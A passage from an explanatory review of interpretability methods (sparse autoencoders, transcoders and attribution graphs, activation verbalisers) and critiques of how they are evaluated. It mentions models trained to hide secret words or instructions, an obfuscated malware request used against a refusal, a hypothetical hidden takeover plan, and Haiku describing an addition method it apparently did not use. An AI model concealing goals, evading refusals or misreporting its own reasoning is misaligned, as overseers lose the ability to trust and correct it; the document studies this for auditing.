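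One of those features corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when Anthropic's researchers boosted it, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant, and stopped when they reversed the boost. This is evidence that the direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works, because pushing hard along a direction can change the output even if the model makes little use of it at normal strengths. According to Exame, Anthropic acknowledged at the time that mapping representations was not enough to explain all of the model's computations and did not in itself show that safety had improved.

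### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so no one can check an SAE's features against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from an average of about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, all with the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

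The SAEs were scored on explained variance and recovery. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always returning the average activation. Recovery measures how close the SAE's nearest direction is to each true feature.

| | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All features equally common: BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none |
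| All features equally common: TopK | – | 99.9% |
| Some features much rarer than others: BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% |
| Some features much rarer than others: TopK | 0.71 | 43% |

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. It could still explain two thirds of the variance because it had so many directions to choose from. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of around 0.34 with it. That direction alone accounts for about 12% of the activation's squared length, and the SAE can add about 19 more directions. Random concepts worked in concept layers for the same reason.

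TopK's near-perfect score shows that the problem can be solved and that the choice of design matters. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features, which leaves fewer alternative descriptions for training to find.

Real networks probably resemble the second setting more, where the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. At the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 7 to 9% of features make up roughly 50 to 60% of all appearances, so an SAE that found exactly those would describe much of what usually happens. But it would miss most of the rare features, and a safety researcher may care most about something that the model represents only once in a hundred thousand passages.

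The artificial features occur independently of each other, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data could only make the task harder. That seems likely but not certain, because training might arrange a model's features more neatly than random directions.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations by comparing them with versions whose learned parts they had replaced, wholly or partly, with random ones. Most of the results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used three random baselines:

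- With a *frozen decoder*, the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the patterns that make each feature respond are random. Training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

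They compared these with fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, the interpretability of labels, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates examples of a known concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and measures how well a probe on that feature classifies them. Causal editing swaps some features between inputs to change one fact and leave others alone. For instance, replacing some of the features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo" should change the model's answer about the country to Japan but leave its answer about the language as French.

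| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise these figures, which are close, but the near-ties come mostly from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from purely random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction, such as a true feature. Two unrelated directions in the layer they studied typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can bring a direction much closer to a true feature while staying within the 0.8 limit.

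The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. Explained variance fell to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. Only about 30% of the features from a frozen encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7. On causal editing, a frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE at similar sparsity. This score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's improvement over that baseline was therefore between a third and a half of the trained SAE's.

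Sparse probing is the exception. At one level of sparsity, BatchTopK scored 0.70 with either a trained or a fully frozen decoder, and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. A good result on this test is therefore very weak evidence that the SAE's features are the model's own.

The comparison shows that high scores on the usual tests don't prove an SAE's features are meaningful. The features may still be meaningful, because two SAEs can get the same score for different reasons, and a trained SAE may be better in ways these tests don't measure. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how SAEs are evaluated, not a judgment on SAEs themselves. They suggest that a new design should beat the frozen versions by a wide margin before its scores count as evidence. They did not test transcoders,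 a related tool that imitates a step of the model's computation (see the next section).

### Untrained models and different random seeds

Other researchers randomised the model instead of the SAE, fitting SAEs to transformers with random, untrained weights. They found that the usual summary scores are often not enough to determine whether an SAE has captured anything complex that the model learned in training, although some features of trained models did clearly reflect learned computation. One explanation they suggest is that text already contains many sparse properties, which a random network largely preserves. If so, a feature labelled "legal language" may reflect the text more than the model.

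Repeated training runs on the same data also produce SAEs with different features, according to a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose that Korznikov and colleagues cite. This may happen because several descriptions can fit an activation equally well, as the French example suggests. Another possible reason comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who noticed that an SAE's loss stops improving early, while many of its directions are still near their random starting points. If small adjustments are enough for a good reconstruction, the features an SAE learns will depend partly on its random start.

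Two different sets of features might both be informative, just as two people could divide a library into different subjects and both classify every book correctly. The disagreement is a bigger problem for claims about *the* features of a model, especially claims that a feature is absent. If one SAE has a feature for deception and another does not, its absence from the second is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

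### Practical tasks and the replies

Researchers have also tested whether SAEs help with tasks that are useful in their own right. Korznikov and colleagues cite several negative results from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues, among others, found in a case study on probing that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs underperformed on practical applications. SAEs also did worse than simple baselines at steering on the AxBench benchmark, though a later paper claims in its title that they can outperform those baselines.

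Some of this is to be expected, because a probe on the raw activations has access to everything the SAE had, plus labelled examples of the concept the researcher wants to find. The SAE compresses the activations without using those labels and loses some information. If the best evidence of a harmful request lies in the 15% of the variance that an SAE fails to explain, a classifier that uses only the SAE's features can't detect that evidence.

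The pressure towards sparsity can also make a feature unreliable, a failure that researchers call feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when the text mentions a dog. The SAE could reconstruct the activation using both features, with a total strength of 2, or using a single direction halfway between them, with a strength of 1.41. The sparsity penalty increases with total strength, so training favors using the combined direction for dogs and keeping "animal" for other animals. Anyone using the "animal" feature to detect animals would then miss dogs.

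Defenders of SAEs reply that better designs can fix many of these problems. The synthetic test partly supports them, since TopK recovered far more features than the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues chose BatchTopK and JumpReLU for their main experiments partly because those designs lead SAEBench, a standard benchmark. But both were among the worst at recovering known features, so a better benchmark score may not mean that an SAE has found more of the right features. Work on SAEs continues despite the negative results, and Neuronpedia lists SAEs for recent models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

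A different reply is that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. Someone who already knows what to look for can train a probe. When nobody knows, an SAE can suggest ideas that a researcher then tests in some other way. De Santis and colleagues used an SAE this way, and auditors have used SAEs to look for hidden behaviours, as a later section describes.

This defence is better because it requires less of the SAE. A false lead wastes some time but does no other harm if an independent test follows. The defence is also consistent with the random-baseline results, because even a largely random SAE can point a researcher to a real pattern. But it doesn't help anyone who needs a complete list of discoveries. In the synthetic test, the SAEs missed the rare features, and an unknown concept worth discovering may well be rare.

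Even a perfect SAE might not give a complete account of a model. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* examines the idea that a large enough catalogue of features would fully describe a model. This requires both that the whole computation consists of features and that each feature means something to people. The essay points out that the true units might be directions in superposition, as the hypothesis says, but that many of them might not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

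### The claim that neurons are already readable

Nick Cammarata has questioned whether networks need splitting into features at all. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata co-authored the 2020 research that treated neurons as the building blocks of vision models, later started OpenAI's work on automatic labelling, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the essay at length.

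Cammarata now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars is detecting a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle have in common. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is good evidence for the new label, because the label "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to pool tables. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

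Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things too. Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated things in the same neuron. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

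In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. If so, a neuron with an unrelated job at each pole would count as two single-job poles, so the share of whole neurons with a single job may be lower than 90%. He says results are similar in models with up to trillions of parameters and that a companion paper will give the details.

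Some accounts contrast the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata could interpret at OpenAI in 2023. thezvi warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons. In a random sample of 500 neurons from that model, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70%. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the more important uncertainty is what counts as one meaning and whether that standard has changed since 2023.

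Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he considers the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. For example, we can see how the "do it yourself" neuron's responses are related once someone tells us its history, but a person who knew only that it detected "iy" would not have predicted the last one. A faithful explanation has to make that kind of prediction, so finding a resemblance among the responses afterwards is not enough.

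Cammarata answers, "Polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron." An observer with better tools may find a unity that others missed, as he did with the V shape, but an observer who looks hard enough may also find unity where there isn't any. A random baseline would help to tell these cases apart. Researchers could mix the activations of randomly chosen neurons, give the same reader the passages that activate each mixture most, and count how often the reader finds one main job. If the reader finds one for close to 90% of the mixtures, the audit is weak evidence about neurons.

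Independent work supports the more modest claim that researchers can sometimes do without an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, give as sparse a description as SAE features do. They used these neurons to trace the parts of a model that cause particular behaviours. A sparse description involves only a few neurons for each output, but each of those neurons may still have several meanings.

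Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network either. Korznikov and colleagues fitted their SAEs to the residual stream, the running total that layers read from and add to. Its individual numbers are not neurons of the kind Cammarata studied. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes research by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of four families of open models. They found that the directions for different tokens (words or pieces of words) overlap, and that the overlap is inversely proportional to the model's width. Some overlap is unavoidable because these models have tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions. The overlap is strong evidence of superposition for tokens, but it doesn't show how the models represent more abstract concepts.

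Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Its most optimistic conclusion, which he calls "highly speculative", is that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs. He expects the work to get easier over time, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. That may be right, but 2 to 4% of a model with millions of neurons is at least tens of thousands of unexplained units. Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Correct labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan, because it would depend on how the network combines them.

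## Replacement models that trace a computation step by step

An SAE describes a model's activations at one point, but it does not show how the model computes the next layer's activations from them. Nanda's worry about the neurons for pointed objects and socks concerned this gap. Researchers have therefore built tools that imitate this computation. They replace part of the original model with the imitation and trace how the features of this replacement model lead to an output.

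### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens using two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers process each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

A transcoder approximates one MLP layer. It takes the MLP's input, computes how active each of a large set of features should be, and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of the active features' directions. It is trained like an SAE, except that an SAE reconstructs its own input. Transcoders let a researcher calculate how strongly a feature at one layer drives a feature at a later layer without analyzing the MLPs in between.

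Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let *x*ₗ be the residual stream at layer *l* and *y*ₗ the output of the MLP there. The strengths of the features at layer *l* are

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ),

and the CLT's prediction of *y*ₗ is

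*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*a*ₗ.

The matrix *E*ₗ determines what activates each feature, and *D*ₖₗ determines what the features at layer *k* contribute to layer *l*. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

*L* = Σₗ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(*c*‖*d*ᵢ‖*a*ᵢ).

The first sum is the prediction error across all layers. The second runs over every feature *i*, where *d*ᵢ stands for all of that feature's output weights and λ and *c* are settings. Because tanh levels off at 1, strengthening a feature that is already clearly active adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

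Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from October 2024. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours.

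The replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP output and keeps the original model's attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easiest tokens, so the rate on ordinary text may well be higher.

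### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor guide to why the original gave its answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction.
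3. Freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on the others, at the values recorded in the original. Do the same for the numbers that the model divides by to keep its activations at a steady scale.

The result, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's output exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss, so the match is guaranteed and is no evidence that the features are right. Suppose a layer computes *x*² and its transcoder computes 2*x*. On a prompt where *x* = 3, the layer gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error term is 3 and the corrected transcoder computes 2*x* + 3. This matches the layer at *x* = 3, but at *x* = 5 it gives 13 instead of 25.

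With attention and scaling frozen, every direct effect between two features is linear. If a source feature *s* has strength *a*ₛ and a fixed connection *w*ₛₜ to a target feature *t*, its effect on the target is

*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ.

The total input to a feature is the sum of these effects. If a feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 3, 1 and −1.5 from three other features, its total input is 2.5, so it becomes active. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs, and its edges are the values *A*ₛₜ.

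Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to one. If *M* is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

*M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

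The researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a range of behaviours in Haiku. Addition is the clearest case because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could record a feature's activity on all of them instead of guessing its meaning from samples of text.

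For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows parallel paths. In one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. In the others, features for the rough size of each number activate features for a sum near 92. The paths combine to produce 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such an intermediate step. Before its threshold is applied, a feature's input *f* is a linear function of the two numbers (plus a constant), so

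*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

If a feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side would be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. Therefore, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of a carry. They propose that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The model's description is partly right, since the model does seem to use a memorised table for single digits. The graph cannot strictly rule out a carry, because it does not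 capture everything in the model.

The interventions only partly support the traced account, because the graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change but not always what it would change to. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model by setting them to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the rest of the ones-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the ones digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

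A more exact test used a text without a written sum. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This is better evidence than the suppression experiments because the specific new output could be predicted from the feature's label in an unfamiliar setting. Similarly, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing the features for Texas with features for California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

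Ameisen and colleagues report numerous mistakes when they labelled these addition features from text samples alone, such as taking a 6 + 9 feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. They could correct such errors by checking every possible sum. Labels in other domains can be unreliable too, and this check isn't always possible there, since nobody can list every possible harmful request, for example.

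### How much the error terms carry

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from features instead of error terms. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's influential nodes comes from features and tokens. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the influence on the output that can be traced through features back to the prompt's tokens. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features, only about 64% of the influence can be traced back two steps without reaching an error term.

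| Study and prompts | Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one example prompt | Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| | Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, average of 100 prompts | Cross-layer, active features budgeted layer by layer | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| | Cross-layer, one budget shared by all layers | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The second pair of rows comes from *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which compares ways of dividing a budget of active features among the layers of a cross-layer transcoder. Scores from different prompts and models are not directly comparable. In the example from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder scores higher than separate ones, mainly on the replacement score. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, sharing one budget among all the layers raises both scores slightly, but more than a third of the influence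 on the output still starts from error terms that nobody can interpret.

The average also doesn't show that error terms dominate in some cases. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Haiku refused a malware request whose wording an attacker had scrambled. They could not find where the refusal came from, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms. They suggest that the CLT did poorly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. This is a serious limit for safety work, where the inputs that matter are often unusual.

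### The same activations by a different route

Error terms at least show where the replacement fails. The main objection is that a replacement could match the original perfectly and still compute its output differently. Suppose a network has one positive input *x* and two MLP layers. The first computes *u* = *x*, and the second computes the output *v* = 3*u*. A CLT could imitate both layers with a single feature that detects *x* and contributes *x* to *u* and 3*x* to *v*.

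| What happens when *x* = 2 | *u* | *v* in the original | *v* in the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Set *x* to zero before the first layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set *u* to zero after the first layer | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The replacement reproduces both layers exactly on every positive input, but its graph would show *x* affecting *v* directly, although in the original *x* affects *v* only through *u*.

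Something similar may happen in real graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer show a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the CLT merges them into features at the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but the longer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues write that the CLT is unfaithful on this point if the same reinforcement happens in the original model.

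Ameisen and colleagues accept the objection and reply that two features of the training should reduce the problem. They train the CLT on a broad range of text, and they require it to match the original model at every layer, not only at the output. Requiring a match at every layer rules out many wrong routes, but the example above satisfies that requirement completely. They do not claim that either feature is a guarantee, and they rely on interventions to check the result.

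In one of two tests of how well the graphs predict interventions, they ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and recorded the change in the features downstream. The correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the feature pairs. This is fairly strong, but it measures the ranking of effects and not their size.

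They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original 18-layer model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. The disagreement then grew from layer to layer, and the effects differed far more in size than in direction. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction, despite reconstructing activations better. Transcoders trained separately for each layer scored broadly similarly on direction, so the shortcuts across layers are probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

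The case studies look more successful than these measurements suggest, partly because some of their checks are easy to pass. The usual intervention changes a feature over a range of layers and holds the MLP outputs in those layers fixed. If feature A excites B in the graph, and B excites C, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, because with attention frozen B's input is a fixed linear function of A's output. Only the effects on C and on the final answer test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the answer. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, which is why the change from 1995 to 1998 is more convincing than the weakening of intermediate features.

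### Replications and later tests

Researchers can test the method more directly on a task whose mechanism they already know. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien partly worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT with 589,824 features that was trained on GPT-2 Small and matched it on 59% of tokens.

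The CLT found relevant features, but they differed from the known neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" strongly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year was, so it could favour 62 even after a starting year of 90. Another influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Some features had very narrow roles, and one contributed only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire plausibly suggests that selecting features from a single prompt may have brought in distractors, and that measuring each feature's effect in isolation may miss how they work together. The study did not intervene on the features, so it is unclear whether the CLT divided up the same computation differently or found a different one.

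Other tests compare only outputs. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on the study's task prompts. The paper concludes from this that the quality of the replacement cannot explain why one type of circuit was missing from the graphs. That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement can give the same answer without containing the original's circuits.

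*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator, by replacing all 32 of its MLPs with transcoders, without error terms. On the same prompts, the replacement model produced images with the same composition and style but different textures, small objects and edges. The paper presents this as evidence that the transcoders are faithful enough for tracing circuits. The result is good evidence that the transcoders lose little information, since errors could have accumulated over 32 layers, but it does not test whether the replacement computes the image through the same steps as the original.

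*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a more demanding approach by Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who study whether models plan rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues had found that, before Haiku wrote a line ending in "rabbit", features for that word were already active at the end of the previous line. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. Hanna and Ameisen accept a claim of planning only if the features predict the word before the model writes it and also causally affect that word. Because the claim can fail either test, it is easier to trust than a graph that merely looks sensible.

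More groups can now run such tests. Anthropic has released an open-source library for finding circuits, and researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in these examples the traced mechanisms are a small fraction of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, which is a reasonable use of a selected sample.

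Many of the failures involve attention. The method freezes attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it omits the important step, in which attention finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

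In principle, researchers could attribute each attention pattern to pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. Ameisen and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and that several attention components may carry out a function together. They call this one of the most important problems for future work. The 2026 replacement models in *DifFRACT* and *Cross-Layer TopK* still replace only the MLPs.

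The graphs also show only active features, although a model's answer can depend on inactive ones. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to know why the features that make it decline were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Someone without a hypothesis would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

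Finally, each graph covers a single prompt. A CLT has fixed connections between features that apply to every prompt, and these could in theory describe the whole replacement model. In practice, many of the largest connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect when the model processes ordinary text. Weighting the connections by how often their features are active together removes much of this interference, but it can hide cases where one feature consistently suppresses another. The researchers could read most of the fixed connections for addition, where they could limit the analysis to a few thousand features, but they found most of the others hard to understand.

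## Translating activations into sentences

Researchers have to label the features in an attribution graph and then work out what the graph means. A verbaliser is meant to avoid both steps. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in text, so a researcher can ask what an activation contains and get a sentence back. However, the verbaliser may produce a fluent answer from the question or its own knowledge, using little information from the activation.

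### From Patchscopes to Activation Oracles

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, need no training. They run the target model on some text, copy the activation of one token, and insert it into a second prompt such as "The name of the city is". The model's continuation is the description. This can work because the model that processes the inserted activation is usually a copy of the one that produced it.

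LatentQA, also from 2024, trained the verbaliser on conversations in which the assistant had instructions to behave in a certain way, for instance like a pirate. The verbaliser receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers know the right answers because they know the instructions.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on about a million examples of three kinds:

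- questions and answers from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true
- prediction tasks, in which the oracle sees activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens before or after them.

The prediction tasks need no labels, so any text can supply more of them. In all three, the oracle learns to write an answer that the researchers already know. A question about a film review works as follows:

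1. Run the target model on the review and record the activations of three tokens at one layer, say layer 18.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, three placeholders and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" The review itself does not appear.
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder.
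4. Let the oracle answer. If it has read the activations of a favourable review correctly, it says yes.

The addition in step 3 follows the formula

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖,

which rescales *v* to the length of *h*. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation *v* of (0, 2) then becomes (0, 5), and *h*′ is (3, 9).

### Recovering planted secrets

The most useful tests plant a secret in a model through further training, so that the answer is in the model's weights but not in the text it reads. In the Taboo test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. Another model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows encoded instructions that it will not reveal. The oracle recovered these instructions 59% of the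 time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool.

These results are impressive because the oracle wasn't trained on activations from secretly modified models. But it still named the wrong word about four times in five, and it often gives an answer even when its confidence is low. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, it also did worse than starting a sentence like "The secret is" and having the model complete it, which was the best method that didn't use the model's internals.

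Later designs try to make the answers easier to check or to improve the training. Huang and colleagues' Predictive Concept Decoders reduce the activation to a short list of learned concepts, and a language model answers from that list. The list limits what the answer can draw on from the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this forces the answers to be mechanistically grounded, but the language model can still add its own assumptions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with both the LatentQA conversations and the prediction task. It proposes better conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but suggests that a better unsupervised task would probably bring the largest gains.

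### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined whether verbalisers report any information from the target model that a person could not learn from its input. They began with a test from earlier studies, in which a verbaliser reads activations from a text about, say, the United States and has to name the country's currency. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question but no activations.

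| What the answering model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with LatentQA training | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, without training (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The figures are average accuracies over six kinds of fact. A model that saw only the text did at least as well as either verbaliser, so success on this test is not evidence that a verbaliser conveys private information.

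A second control tested whether a verbaliser could succeed by text inversion, which means recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct text from Llama's activations, then gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstructed text and the questions. The ordinary Llama matched or beat the LatentQA verbaliser on four of the six kinds of fact and came within 0.08 on the other two. This shows that text inversion would be enough to answer the questions about this well, but it doesn't prove that verbalisers use it.

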